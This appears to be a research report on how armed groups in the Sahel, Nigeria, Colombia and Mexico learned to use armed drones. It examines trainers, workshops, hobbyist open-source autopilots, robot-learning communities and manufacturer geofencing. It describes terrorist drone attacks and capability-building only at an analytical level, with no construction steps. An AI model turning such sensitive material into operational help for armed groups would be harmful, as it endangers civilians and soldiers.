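Lyammouri concludes that a shortage of drones, rather than of skill, probably now limits the Sahel's groups. They have used advanced methods, but rarely on a large scale, and they have no industry or state sponsor to supply them. Ukraine, by comparison, made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024. Skilled people may still be scarce, though. When the separatists and JNIM seized parts of the Malian city of Kidal in April 2026, the separatists' footage showed only four drone strikes, which Lyammouri attributes to a lack of operators, limited supplies and unreliable aircraft.

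### Nigeria: from trials to workshops

Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), a splinter of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram that operates around Lake Chad, has used drones to scout and support attacks since about 2020. In April 2023, Daily Maverick's *Iswap use of tech and cybercrime systems could intensify Lake Chad Basin* reported that the group was testing drones for carrying bombs. The research came from the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, which also published it as *ISWAP’s use of tech could prolong Lake Chad Basin violence*.

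By then, ISWAP had good access to information. Former members told the institute that ISWAP's media department used satellite internet, spent about $6,000 a month on data and was in regular contact with the Islamic State. Even so, another 20 months passed before ISWAP's first known armed drone attack.

On 24 December 2024, four drones carrying grenades injured at least five soldiers at a Nigerian army base. The Institute for Security Studies' *Lake Chad Basin insurgents raise the stakes with weaponised drones* records two more attacks soon afterwards.

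The UN experts who monitor sanctions on the Islamic State and al-Qaeda reported in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 July 2025 from the Chair* (2025) that 13 Islamic State trainers had come to the Lake Chad area from the Middle East by late 2024. The trainers helped ISWAP acquire, assemble and use the drones it is thought to have flown in those first attacks. The experts rely on what governments tell them, and governments at war with ISWAP may prefer to blame outsiders. But former ISWAP fighters separately told the Institute for Security Studies that the Islamic State had sent military trainers.

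The group seems to have become more self-sufficient since then. On 26 November 2026 the institute published *Wiring the insurgency*, a study by its researcher Taiwo Adebayo that draws on interviews with recent defectors and security officials. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) gives the fullest account of its findings. ISWAP's weapons-making dates back to 2013, when insurgents looted a technical college in the town of Bama and used the equipment to set up their first workshops. The group now has purpose-built workshops on islands in Lake Chad, where it makes explosives and fits them to commercial drones.

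Press reports of the study may overstate the scale of this production. ABC News' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones for attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that ISWAP has moved from looting drones to making them on a commercial scale with in-house experts. Yet ACLED attributes only 15 drone attacks to the group from 2024 to mid-November 2026. Both articles also describe ISWAP arming commercial drones, so its workshops probably convert more drones than they build. ISWAP may no longer need visiting experts, but it still depends on imported aircraft and on smugglers to bring in its equipment.

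ISWAP has no state sponsor. Adebayo considers this one of the most notable things about its progress, in an analysis republished by allAfrica (2026). The Islamic State instead provides some of the support a sponsor would, including technical guidance and money. Cash and satellite equipment reach ISWAP from the United Arab Emirates through currency dealers in Nigeria and by a second route through Chad. Adebayo writes that the Islamic State also pays ISWAP's fighters for the weapons they capture, according to a fixed price list.

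ISWAP may have begun to help other groups. In January 2026 the Islamic State's branch in the Sahel attacked the airport in Niamey, the capital of Niger. Serwat (2026), in *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack*, notes that fighters in a video of the attack spoke Kanuri, a language more common around Lake Chad, and suggests that ISWAP's more experienced drone operators may have supported them. This is a reasonable guess, but the Sahel branch has members from many places, and sources disagree about whether the drones carried explosives.

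### Colombia and Mexico

Colombia has had far more drone attacks than West Africa. Its armed groups, which include factions of the FARC guerrillas that rejected the 2016 peace agreement, compete for profits from drug trafficking and illegal mining. The Ideas for Peace Foundation, a Colombian think tank, reported that these groups carried out 323 drone attacks from January to September 2026, 95% more than in the same months of 2025 (*Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks*, Associated Press, published by WGAU, 2026).

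The Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia’s Defences* (2026) gives a slightly different total of 318 attacks by 1 October. The two counts cover nearly the same nine months, so the difference of five most likely comes from late reports or a few doubtful cases. By either count, Colombia averaged more than one attack a day. The 95% increase implies about 166 attacks in the first nine months of 2025, so drone attacks were already routine by then.

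President Abelardo de la Espriella describes the increase as retaliation for his government's security crackdown. Retaliation can explain only a small part of the increase, because the count starts in January and he took office on 7 August.

The best evidence from Colombia is about skills the armed groups taught themselves. In late November 2026, police in the southern city of Pasto seized three 3D printers and arrested five suspected members of the largest FARC faction. Police said the site had been making parts for drones and explosives. Camilo Mendoza, a retired air force major, told the Associated Press that groups began making their own drones as it became harder to import them legally. A workshop like this fits in an ordinary house, so the groups can produce equipment in cities they do not control, whereas the Islamic State manufactured its equipment on territory it held.

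Colombian groups reached a very high rate of attacks, though the evidence that foreigners trained them is weaker than in Mali and Nigeria. They may have had such help, but they also had several years to practise. Their first attacks date from 2018, and attacks increased sharply only in the past few years.

Mexican drug cartels began adapting quadcopters for smuggling in the early 2010s, according to Matilde Gamba's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (GNET, 2026). Over the past four years or so, the Jalisco and Sinaloa cartels have routinely used drones to attack rivals and the police, and have also used them to frighten civilians. Gamba argues that cartels learn from online combat footage and technical discussion of the war in Ukraine. Some members may also have tried to get combat experience in Ukraine itself. They would be unlikely to take that risk if online material were enough.

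### Why teachers mattered

Much of what a drone crew needs is tacit knowledge that is hard to get from a manual. A manual can describe an aircraft's parts and controls, but an experienced teacher can watch a beginner fly, spot a recurring mistake and explain its cause in minutes. A group working alone may lose several aircraft before it finds the cause. Experienced teachers also help crews learn to organise themselves, keep equipment working and judge when a pilot is ready.

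ISWAP is the clearest example. For at least 20 months it had drones, explosives, satellite internet and the intention to combine them, but it carried out no known armed drone attack. It then made three attacks in quick succession at about the time the trainers arrived. Better equipment may explain part of this, because the trainers also helped ISWAP acquire drones and the aircraft on the market had improved since 2023. Teaching still seems the most likely explanation, because it was the biggest known change in those months.

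The separatists' experience suggests that armed groups need a lot of practice after their lessons. Their course lasted 30 days, but they waited about ten months before using drones in battle, a period Ramadane described as training. JNIM, which is not known to have taken a course, attacked sooner, and its bombs did not explode. This contrast is what we would expect if guided practice matters, though one failed attack is weak evidence because experienced groups' bombs also fail.

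Groups also get better by carrying out attacks. Lyammouri rated the skill of the operators behind the recorded attacks in West Africa, and the share rated basic fell from about 71% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. The ratings depend on his judgement, and the mix of groups changed between the two years, but a drop that large probably reflects some learning.

Al-Shabaab, the Somali affiliate of al-Qaeda, shows that contact with experienced people is not always enough for a group to start using armed drones. It controls territory, has recruited engineers and has close ties to the Houthis, a Yemeni movement with a large drone programme. The UN has reported that al-Shabaab sent several hundred fighters to Yemen for training. Yet as of October 2025, Dass knew of no attack in which the group had used an armed drone. The training may have covered other things, or al-Shabaab may have had less need of drones.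 It may also have had trouble obtaining them, because security forces in northern Somalia intercepted a shipment of armed drones in September 2024 that was apparently on its way to the group.

Trainers can pass on methods, but the Sahel's armed groups now seem to need more drones than they can buy and smuggle, and a foreign sponsor could supply them. After trainers came to ISWAP, it could carry out armed drone attacks, but it averaged well under one a month. Colombia's groups started more slowly but now carry out more drone attacks in a typical month than ISWAP has in its entire history.

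Milnes and Lyammouri suggest that JNIM may also have had technical help from AI models that anyone can download and use offline. That would be an important new source of instruction, but they infer it from what people have done in other conflicts and document no case of JNIM using such a model. Adebayo likewise treats ISWAP's use of advanced AI as unconfirmed.

### Lone actors and small cells

People acting alone or in small cells can buy the same drones. *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) describes a series of illustrated instruction manuals that Islamic State supporters have published on encrypted messaging channels since April 2024. Yet most of the lone actors' drone plots that Dass examined failed.

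Several of the plotters had a technical education. In Britain, an engineering doctoral student built a prototype drone that he meant to send to the Islamic State. In Belgium, the suspects in a 2025 plot against the prime minister included a cybersecurity student. In Tennessee, the authorities arrested a man in 2024 as he was preparing to fly explosives into a power station, and he later pleaded guilty.

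These cases fit the idea that instructions can't replace teachers and practice, but they don't prove it. The police stopped many of the plots early, so nobody knows whether the drones would have worked. Lone actors also lack most of the other things that helped the larger groups: a safe place to test equipment, a supply of explosives, money to replace lost aircraft and colleagues to share the work. The lack of any one of these could have been what held them back. The known cases are also mostly ones the police discovered, which may make lone actors look less competent than they are.

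Small cells have had more success when the drone played a supporting role. Court documents suggest that a member of the Michigan National Guard used one to observe a military base he planned to attack. In India, a drone carried weapons across the border to a cell. Both uses are close to what the aircraft was designed for, so they require much less skill than an armed attack.

### How long adoption took

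In the table, attacks count as regular once a group, or all the groups in a country combined, carried out about one a month or more. This threshold is low, but the records for the early years would not support a more exact one.

| Group | First known trial or training | First known armed attack | Regular attacks from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JNIM | not known | September 2023 | about March 2025 | about 18 months from the first attack |
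| FLA separatists | about September 2023 | July 2024 | during 2025 | about 1½ to 2 years from the course |
| ISWAP | 2022 or early 2023 | December 2024 | not yet | more than 3½ years so far |
| Colombian groups | not known | 2018 | 2025 at the latest | up to 7 years |
| Mexican cartels | early 2010s, for smuggling | not known | early 2020s | roughly a decade from first use |

The groups in Mali moved faster than the Islamic State, which took a little over three years to go from buying its first parts to bombing regularly. They started later, with better and cheaper aircraft, and could draw on other groups' experience. Lyammouri found that methods now also spread faster between groups in the Sahel, with one group adopting a method as little as two months after another.

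The starting dates are the least reliable part of the table. Groups test equipment in secret, so the first known trial is only the first one that somebody reported. For JNIM and the Colombian groups, we have to count from the first attack, which leaves out all the preparation before it. In Lyammouri's model, JNIM's preparation takes about three months, but that is an estimate based on training in Ukraine. The dates are too uncertain for the small difference between JNIM and the separatists to mean much.

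Sources disagree about when the Islamic State's Sahel branch first used an explosive drone in Niger. Dass attributes to the branch a one-way drone attack there in May 2025 that killed 64 soldiers. Serwat, ACLED's senior analyst for Africa, wrote in February 2026 that if the branch used an explosive drone in the Niamey airport attack, it would be the group's first use of one in the country.

Counts of attacks vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In early 2026, Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa* cited an ACLED figure of at least 69 JNIM drone strikes in Mali and Burkina Faso, while Serwat gave ACLED's total as more than 100 cases of drone violence. Dass counted at least 17 JNIM attacks up to October 2025, fewer than the two dozen incidents that Milnes and Lyammouri had recorded by that July. Serwat divided 16 ISWAP drone incidents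 into 10 attacks and 6 flights to gather intelligence. Comparing one source's count of incidents with another's count of attacks could easily lead readers to infer growth or decline that never happened.

The larger totals agree more closely. ACLED's count for JNIM, the separatists and their predecessors reached 235 attacks in mid-November 2026, and ISWAP's 15 bring that to 250. Lyammouri had counted 245 by early July for four groups in seven countries, so his count was running somewhat higher. Both sources depend on news reports and on footage that the groups publish, and groups have little reason to publish their failures. Counting attacks also gives the 25 drones at Gao the same weight as a single grenade that misses.

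Better reporting probably explains some of the increase, because journalists and analysts look for drones more than they did in 2023, but it can't explain most of it. JNIM's recorded drone attacks rose from a handful in the first year to well over a hundred in the third, and every source that covers the period shows the growth. The figures are good enough to show that JNIM carries out far more drone attacks than ISWAP, and that Colombia's groups together carry out more than either, but they are too rough to measure any group's progress to within a few months.

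## What did hobbyists and open-source projects contribute?

Hobbyists were teaching one another to build self-flying aircraft years before the Islamic State bought its first drone parts. They worked in public, shared open-source flight software that anyone could download, inspect and change, and answered strangers' questions, so armed groups could have learned from them too. There is good evidence that such groups bought from hobby shops, but much weaker evidence that they relied on open-source flight software.

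### From a forum to an autopilot

Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine Wired, started the DIY Drones forum in May 2007 while experimenting with Lego robotics parts and model planes with his children. He knew nothing about drones. In a post for Dronecode, a foundation for open-source drone software, he recalled setting up the forum mostly to "ask dumb questions in public".

One of the people he met there was Jordi Muñoz, who built a model helicopter that flew itself and won a robotics contest in 2008. The two founded a company, 3D Robotics, which released the first circuit board for an autopilot called ArduPilot in May 2009. A volunteer rewrote the software from scratch that winter. Branwyn wrote in *ArduPilot 2.0 Beta released* that an early version, which used a $25 board, cost less than $100 and did the work of an autopilot costing more than $1,000.

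ArduPilot matured quickly, according to the project's own timeline. A multi-rotor aircraft flew its first fully autonomous mission with the software in April 2011. In 2014 a search team reportedly used it to find a missing light plane in Florida, and in 2015 two developers flew 50 planes together. Developers also added or improved versions for wheeled vehicles, boats and submarines. By October 2014 Anderson counted nearly 60,000 active forum members and more than 100,000 users of the wider platform. He was running 3D Robotics and announcing a partnership at the time, so he had a reason to choose flattering numbers, but the community was clearly large.

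ArduPilot also continued after its sponsors withdrew. 3D Robotics stopped funding the project in March 2016 as it cut jobs, and that September Dronecode's biggest corporate members voted to remove projects with ArduPilot's type of licence. The volunteers had already set up their own non-profit, and they carried on the work. The code was public and the people who understood it lived in many countries, so by then no company could have withdrawn ArduPilot.

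### What a community supplies besides code

A beginner whose aircraft keeps crashing needs help as well as free software. ArduPilot records a log of each flight, and the project's page asks experienced members to read other users' logs, test new versions and edit the manual (ArduPilot). Someone who has seen a fault before can often recognise it from the log. This gives a beginner some of the tacit knowledge that armed groups got from trainers. But the beginner has to post the log and answer questions about the aircraft. A member of an armed group could pose as a hobbyist, but each question would carry some risk of exposure.

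Communities also produce parts that work together. In August 2010 a DIY Drones member began selling frame kits for four-rotor aircraft, and other builders adopted them as their standard. By late 2012 other manufacturers were copying the ArduPilot board. Its main successor, Pixhawk, began as a student project in Zurich. According to the drone software company Auterion, the team threw away three years of work in 2011 and started again. A reliable autopilot was hard to build even for talented specialists, but the team published the hardware design, so later builders could skip those three years. Hobbyists who can't get one board can now buy a compatible one from another seller, and a smuggler could do so just as easily.

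Open-source communities produce experts as well as software, though the experts are their least visible product. Randy, a volunteer, first appears in the ArduPilot timeline in August 2010, when he added support for helicopters. Eighteen months later, the lead developer of the multi-rotor software asked him to take over. Another senior developer left at about the same time to do a doctorate, and a third volunteer took charge of the software for planes. The project could keep going when leaders left because it kept training new ones. Its developers still tell newcomers to pick a bug and "just work on it" rather than wait for someone to assign them one (ArduPilot). The 2025 developer conference included a talk on how to teach users (ArduPilot).

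An armed group needs something similar, since it keeps losing skilled people to air strikes and arrests. The Islamic State built its own version with training flights, standard forms and a central office. It could not easily have adopted the hobbyists' version, because that depends on people showing their work to strangers.

### The pledge and the strikes of June 2025

ArduPilot's developers adopted a code of conduct in January 2018, after the Islamic State's bombing campaign had ended. The code commits them not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot" (ArduPilot (2018)). If they have reason to suspect that development work is for a weapon, they must try to find out its purpose as far as they can. Project leaders can reject code and ban contributors, and the weapons rule applies to developers even when they are not representing the project.

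These terms are fairly strict for a group of volunteers, but they bind only those who join the development team. Someone who downloads the software never agrees to them and doesn't have to tell anyone how they plan to use it.

In an undated thread on the ArduPilot forum, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a user describes seeing daily images of military drones, especially from the Middle East, with familiar hobby parts and software. A developer replies that this is regrettable but that the team can do little except refuse to support or advertise such uses. The developer acknowledges that people have used ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts but doesn't name any armed group.

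Refusing support is hard because members have to guess what a question is for. The developer pointed out that the project supports search-and-rescue equipment, which can be hard to distinguish from a weapon. Another member said they had become selective about whom to help for much the same reason. The discussion soon turned to examples of military use, and someone asked whether the thread could be closed.

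On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled deep into Russia. *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* (404 Media) reported that the drones ran ArduPilot. Anderson confirmed this in a comment below footage of the attack and added that he had launched the software from his basement 18 years earlier. Jason Short, another of the original developers, wrote that he would never have predicted this and "just wanted to make flying robots".

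Hamill (2025), in *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*, cites two estimates of the damage, a Ukrainian figure of up to 40 aircraft and an American one of about 20 hit, of which 10 were wrecked. Even by the lower estimate, free hobby software helped destroy some of the most valuable aircraft in the Russian air force.

The strikes show that the software is good enough for a very demanding operation and the code of conduct did not stop a determined user. They are much weaker evidence about non-state groups. According to Hamill, Ukraine's security service spent 18 months planning the attack. It could also draw on a national drone industry and thousands of experienced pilots, and could presumably have bought or written another autopilot if ArduPilot had not existed. An armed group that downloaded the same files would have had the software but almost nothing else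 that made the operation work.

The developers had no say in this, and some defenders of open source think they shouldn't have. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, told Hamill that open-source licences don't restrict who uses software or why, and that lawmakers should decide this. Brock compared restricting open source because of the strikes to banning knives after a knife attack. The comparison is fair for an autopilot that also guides rescue aircraft, but it doesn't establish how much a particular release helps a particular kind of user. For armed groups, that depends on whether they ever needed the code.

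### Did armed groups use the code?

The Islamic State's best-known drones almost certainly did not rely on open-source autopilots. The group dropped its bombs mainly from ready-made quadcopters that came with the manufacturer's own flight software, so its members did not need to install an autopilot, understand one or ask anyone about it.

The hobby market helped the group in other ways. Rassler found the popular online hobby shop HobbyKing on the group's equipment lists, with prices exact to the cent, which suggests that members copied them from websites. The group also built fixed-wing drones from wood or from the bodies of ordinary model planes. Its orders didn't stand out because so many people were buying the same things for fun; according to Vice's *How the Islamic State Gets Its Drones*, "It just looked as if hobbyists were ordering drones."

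Rassler also cites a 2016 report that the Islamic State was asking engineers and scientists for technical help through channels on Telegram, a messaging service. These channels look like a closed imitation of DIY Drones. This suggests that the group wanted the kind of help such a community provides, but preferred its own community, where it could discuss weapons openly.

Open-source software would have been most useful for the homemade planes, which came with no flight software, but the available evidence doesn't show whether the group used it. In February 2016, investigators from Conflict Armament Research entered a drone workshop that the group had abandoned in the Iraqi city of Ramadi. They found plywood bodies, foam wings and a gyroscope, which suggested that someone was working on navigation. They found no controllers, so nobody could tell what software the aircraft used (Popular Science's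 *What We Know About ISIS's Scratch-built Drones*). Basil Hassan's network also bought drone computers in Copenhagen. Many such boards can run open-source code, but the purchases don't show what software the network installed.

First-person-view drones are a more likely case, because many of them run Betaflight, free software that hobbyists developed for drone racing. It keeps the aircraft responsive and leaves the steering to the pilot. One participant in the ArduPilot thread guessed that Betaflight's developers had never expected to see it in a war either. Armed groups that fly these drones, such as the separatists in Mali, are probably using open-source code, whether or not they know it. This is an inference from the type of aircraft. Sellers often install the software before shipping, so using it doesn't mean that a group took part in an open-source community or learned from one.

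Other groups have used techniques that hobbyists made common. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in December 2024, had its own drone factories and made components with 3D printers, according to *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief for Australia's Lowy Institute (Paterson and Khalil, 2026). In Myanmar, the Chin National Army has a unit that modifies commercial drones to resist jamming. It is unclear from these examples which flight software either group used. Some of the most capable non-state programmes relied more on a government than on hobbyists. Hezbollah in Lebanon flew Iranian-made drones as early as 2004, and the Houthis also received Iranian technical help.

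Some writers go further than this evidence allows. IndraStra's *ArduPilot* (2025) argues that any group "with technical know-how" can repurpose consumer drones for military use because ArduPilot is free to download. This may well be true, but it is a claim about what groups could do, and many of them lacked the know-how it assumes.

The record probably understates the use of open-source code, because investigators have mostly traced drones through serial numbers, invoices and payments, and a free download leaves none of these. Still, the Islamic State's bombing campaign, the largest early case, needed a mass market in cheap, reliable quadcopters, but it would have gone ahead much as it did if ArduPilot had never existed.

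### Learning robotics at home

The closest equivalent to DIY Drones for today's robots is the community around LeRobot, a free software library from Hugging Face. The library covers training a robot by teleoperation, from recording the examples to running the finished model. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* explains each step and points beginners to a browser tool that replaces typed commands, free online notebooks for people who don't own a robot, and a chat server for help.

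The hardware is cheap as well. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) puts the parts for a basic SO-100 or SO-101 arm at about €225, and a small wheeled robot with an arm at about €230. ALOHA, a two-armed system from university research, costs around €21,000. Hobbyists can 3D-print many of the parts for the cheaper arms from published designs, as drone builders did with their frames.

By September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in LeRobot's format. Hobbyists and laboratories contribute very different things, which a comparison of two cheap arms with two professional ones (the Panda and the xArm) makes clear:

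| Robot arm | Datasets shared | Recorded episodes | Episodes per dataset | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-100 | 5,161 | 78,510 | about 15 | 278,697 |
| SO-101 | 3,965 | 58,299 | about 15 | 319,586 |
| Panda | 588 | 926,776 | about 1,580 | 1,878,395 |
| xArm | 74 | 450,329 | about 6,090 | 1,107,329 |

Cadene and colleagues write that ACT, the small model they recommend to beginners, can learn a single task from as few as 50 episodes, or recorded attempts at the task. The average hobby dataset has far fewer, so many hobby datasets are probably first experiments. The large datasets that people download most come mainly from organised research projects.

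Hugging Face (2026) reports that the number of robotics datasets on its site rose from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025, making robotics the largest category there. AI World (2025), which compiled the figures, counted only datasets with at least 200 downloads. By November 2026, about 28,600 people had bookmarked LeRobot's code on GitHub, according to Star History. None of these numbers is directly comparable with the 60,000 active members of DIY Drones. Bookmarking a project takes one click, while recording a dataset usually requires a working robot. Probably fewer people have trained a robot themselves than have bookmarked the code, but more than have recorded a dataset.

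Hobbyists who start with ACT learn skills that apply to larger models. LeRobot also runs π0, an earlier version of π0.5, and NVIDIA has added its open GR00T 1.7. These hobbyists can later fine-tune a robot foundation model with much the same commands, and they will already have practice finding faults such as a shifted camera.

### From the tabletop to the street

Much of this experience comes from arms fixed to a table. Recording clean examples, training a model and working out why it failed are useful skills with any robot. But hobbyists don't learn from a tabletop arm how to handle mud, rain, kerbs, flat batteries or a lost radio link, and when the arm makes a mistake, they can put the object back and try again.

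The community has begun to work outdoors. LeRobot supports the Earth Rover Mini, a small four-wheeled robot that people drive remotely along pavements. In 2026 the project behind the rover published almost 4,000 hours of driving data from 453 of these robots in 29 countries. The dataset's page on Hugging Face showed only 67 downloads in the previous month. LeRobot connects to the rover through the manufacturer's cloud service (Mintlify's *EarthRover Mini*), so the manufacturer can see and close the connection when LeRobot is set up this way.

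Professionals have had better results outdoors. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* describes a model that a university team trained to steer a commercial delivery robot along pavements using a single front camera. Paterson and Khalil judge that developing AI-enabled autonomous navigation still requires advanced coding, testing facilities and specialist knowledge. They contrast it with 3D printing, where the machines are easy to buy and maker communities share designs that anyone can modify.

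LeRobot's tools will probably reduce the coding needed before they do much to reduce the testing. Cadene and colleagues say users can train a model in fewer than 100 lines of code and run it in fewer than 40. Testing a vehicle outdoors still takes space, time and spare parts, and people may notice.

Someone who only wants a vehicle to follow a route across open ground doesn't need a learned model. ArduPilot's version for ground vehicles has been free for years, and by 2018 it included simple obstacle avoidance. The robot-learning community mainly adds the ability to handle objects and respond to camera images.

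### Who gains from an open community?

Hugging Face says LeRobot aims to "lower the barrier to entry for robotics" so that everyone can contribute and benefit. That includes people who intend violence, because anyone can read a public manual or run a free notebook. On a pessimistic reading, each improvement in teaching makes the next armed group slightly less dependent on finding an engineer like Hassan. Paterson and Khalil make this argument about 3D printing, which they say reduces the cost, time and expertise needed to modify a drone.

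A more hopeful reading is that the same openness also trains the people who respond to attacks. Ukraine used ArduPilot to defend itself against an invasion, rescue teams use it, and the US Naval Postgraduate School keeps a copy of the code. Communities can also set norms, as ArduPilot's developers did, and their members know the equipment well enough to notice when it appears where it shouldn't. The user who started the military thread had recognised particular boards and software in war footage, which most customs officers could not do.

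Sites that host shared designs can act on such knowledge. After pressure from the US government, Thingiverse, the largest site for 3D-printing files, began scanning uploads for prohibited designs. Paterson and Khalil propose an international list of banned drone-part designs that these sites could check uploads against. They advise keeping the list narrow because heavy restrictions would alienate hobbyists. Fairness is one reason to avoid this. Another is that hobbyists who feel under suspicion are less likely to report a worrying question.

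Both readings are partly right, but the benefits to armed groups are easier to get. Anyone who downloads a manual or a model can use it immediately, whereas a norm or a warning works only if someone sees the problem and acts in time. The forum user, for example, recognised those parts after the drones were already in service. Communities are best at noticing people who ask for help, upload designs or share data, and they have little chance of noticing someone who only reads the manual and downloads the files.

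## Did controls on consumer drones stop armed groups?

Companies and governments have tried to block drone flights over war zones, trace captured drones to the shops that sold them, make drones broadcast an identity, and restrict trade in drones and parts. No such control is known to have kept an organised group from acquiring armed drones. Some controls may still have delayed a group or reduced its attacks, but finding out would take a more careful comparison.

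### Whether, when and at what scale

A counterfactual test compares what happened with what would have happened without a control. Researchers can use it to judge whether the control affected if, when, or at what scale a group gained a capability. The answer is always an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the control.

A control can fail on one part of the test and succeed on another. Suppose an export rule forces a group to spend six months finding a new supplier. The group still gets its drones, but in a battle of about nine months, like the one for Mosul, it would have none for most of the fighting. A rule that halves the number of drones a group can buy affects only the scale of its attacks.

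The effect of controls also depends on whether a group is short of drones or of the skill to use them. Islamic State West Africa Province had drones for years before it used them as weapons, so restricting the supply would probably have made little difference until its trainers arrived. Armed groups in the Sahel now seem to be shorter of drones than of skill, so the same restriction could hurt them a good deal.

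Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of controls on consumer drones, because armed groups hide their purchases and many other things change at once during a war. Dates are often the firmest evidence, because a control introduced after a group's first drone attacks can't have prevented them.

Some controls also help with attribution, which means finding out who bought, sold or flew a drone. This doesn't stop the attack that prompted the investigation, but it can later lead to arrests or cut off a supplier.

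### The no-fly zones over Iraq and Syria

DJI, based in Shenzhen, China, makes most of the world's consumer drones. Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* cites an estimate that its share is 90%. In 2013 the company introduced geofences, software limits that stop a drone from flying in a defined area. A drone inside a restricted zone would not take off. One that approached from outside slowed down and hovered at the edge, and one that got in landed by itself.

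DJI added no-fly zones over Iraq and Syria between 25 and 27 February 2017, according to IBTimes UK. Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* reported that two of them covered all of Mosul, where Iraqi forces were attacking the Islamic State. DJI did not announce the zones. An analyst at an anti-drone firm noticed them in an update to DJI's app, and the press reported them two months later.

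A DJI spokesman would not tell VICE whether a government had asked for the zones (*Why Is Drone Manufacturer DJI Trying to Fight ISIS?*). He said the company "never designed it to be an enforcement mechanism" and did not want an arms race with everyone who might misuse its drones. Islamic State operators reportedly evaded the limits, though Rassler doubts their methods were reliable.

The Islamic State was already bombing Iraqi troops from drones by January 2017. The zones appeared at the end of February, so they can't have changed whether or when the group gained this capability, which settles two parts of the counterfactual test. They could only have changed the scale of the attacks.

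The timing is not enough to tell whether the zones worked. The bombing peaked that spring, after the zones appeared, but drones had become rare by September.

Attacks might have risen even further without the zones. The peak came during the hardest fighting for Mosul, when the group had strong reason to fly as much as it could. The later fall is better explained by the group's loss of territory than by geofencing, and American air strikes and more jammers also contributed. Each of these would have reduced attacks even if DJI had done nothing.

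The attacks also moved to eastern Syria, where *Drone imagery in Islamic State propaganda* (Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage, 2020) describes armed drones in the battles of the second half of 2017. On 24 October, one of them destroyed a Syrian army ammunition depot in a Deir ez-Zor stadium with two bombs. So the group could still carry out a damaging attack eight months after DJI's geofenced zones appeared. But it may have used a drone that DJI didn't make, in which case the attack isn't evidence about DJI's geofence.

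### Why the attack counts can't settle it

The available attack counts are too poor to test the zones' effect by comparing the months before and after they appeared. ARES, a consultancy that advises governments on weapons, estimated from interviews and photographs that the Islamic State carried out at least 200 armed drone attacks in February 2017. Nearly all of that month came before the zones appeared. IMI (2017), a German research group, repeated the figure from a post on Twitter.

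Comparing this estimate with Rassler's 60 to more than 100 attacks a month at the spring peak does not show whether attacks fell once the zones appeared. The estimate is lower by half or more, but Rassler's range is based on press articles from February, so the two figures describe roughly the same weeks.

Nick Waters, an analyst at the investigative group Bellingcat, compiled a database that covers all of 2017. It contains 208 strikes, all taken from images and videos that the Islamic State published. That is about as many as ARES estimated for a single month. Waters told Motherboard that the database leaves out attacks that missed, malfunctioned or ended with the drone shot down. Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage confirmed this when they examined 281 propaganda images of drone strikes. Every image showed a hit, although craters near some of the targets suggested earlier misses.

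This gap matters a lot for judging a geofence, because a geofence works by making flights fail and the group didn't publish its failures. If the zones had grounded half of its drones, the database might still look much the same, as long as the remaining flights produced enough good footage. A proper test would need either the number of flights the software blocked or the manufacturer of each drone the group used before and after February, and the public counts include neither.

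The zones also covered only one company's products. The Islamic State built some of its own aircraft and could buy other brands, many of which had no geofence. DJI's spokesman told VICE that some ordinary customers had already switched to competitors because they disliked the restrictions.

The zones could also hinder people outside the armed groups. Iraqi forces flew consumer drones against the Islamic State, and Murison (2017) pointed out in *DJI GeoFences Parts of Iraq and Syria After Isis Attacks* that nobody knew how the zones would affect those forces. Journalists and other legitimate users could ask DJI for an exemption, but an answer could take several days.

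DJI tightened its controls again in late May 2017. Owners now had to log in and activate their drones, which let the company match each aircraft to the rules of the country it was in. According to Rassler, a drone that wasn't activated lost its live video and could fly no more than 50 metres away and 30 metres high. Those limits would make a quadcopter of little use to a bomber. But the rule came only weeks before the fall of Mosul, so any effect it had is just as hard to separate from other causes.

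Earlier zones might have done more, because in 2015 the Islamic State was still training crews and had not yet worked out how to bomb reliably. Blocking flights then would have deprived it of practice as well as aircraft. The group would probably still have found a way around the limits or bought other brands, so the most likely gain would have been a delay of weeks or months. No company tried this, so that estimate is a guess.

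### Why DJI stopped blocking flights

Eight years later, DJI stopped blocking flights in the United States. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its American no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones". The app now shows an alert, and the pilot decides whether to fly. DJI had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries in January 2024.

DJI gave several reasons. Aviation regulators hold the pilot responsible for a flight, and in over a decade they had never required geofencing. DJI's maps did not always match those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Pilots who already had official permission still had to wait for DJI to unlock their drones, which could delay police and rescue teams. By then, drones in the United States also had to broadcast an identity, which DJI said made enforcement easier.

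DJI made the change four days after one of its drones hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, and while Congress was considering a ban on new DJI products. In a follow-up post, DJI denied that the change was linked to politics and said it had delayed the update for months to make sure it worked. The FAA confirmed to Hunterbrook Media that it does not require geofencing.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, disagreed with the decision. He wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed to aviation safety (Engadget, *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, 2025). He is probably right, but his point concerns pilots who stray near an airport by mistake. A geofence can stop many of them because they aren't trying to get past it, so the evidence doesn't carry over to armed groups.

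In November 2025, DJI extended the change to the rest of the world (DJI, 2025). All remaining no-fly zones were to become warning zones, and the company planned to close its unlocking service in early 2026. The announcement doesn't mention Iraq or Syria, but "all remaining" would include any zones still in force there.

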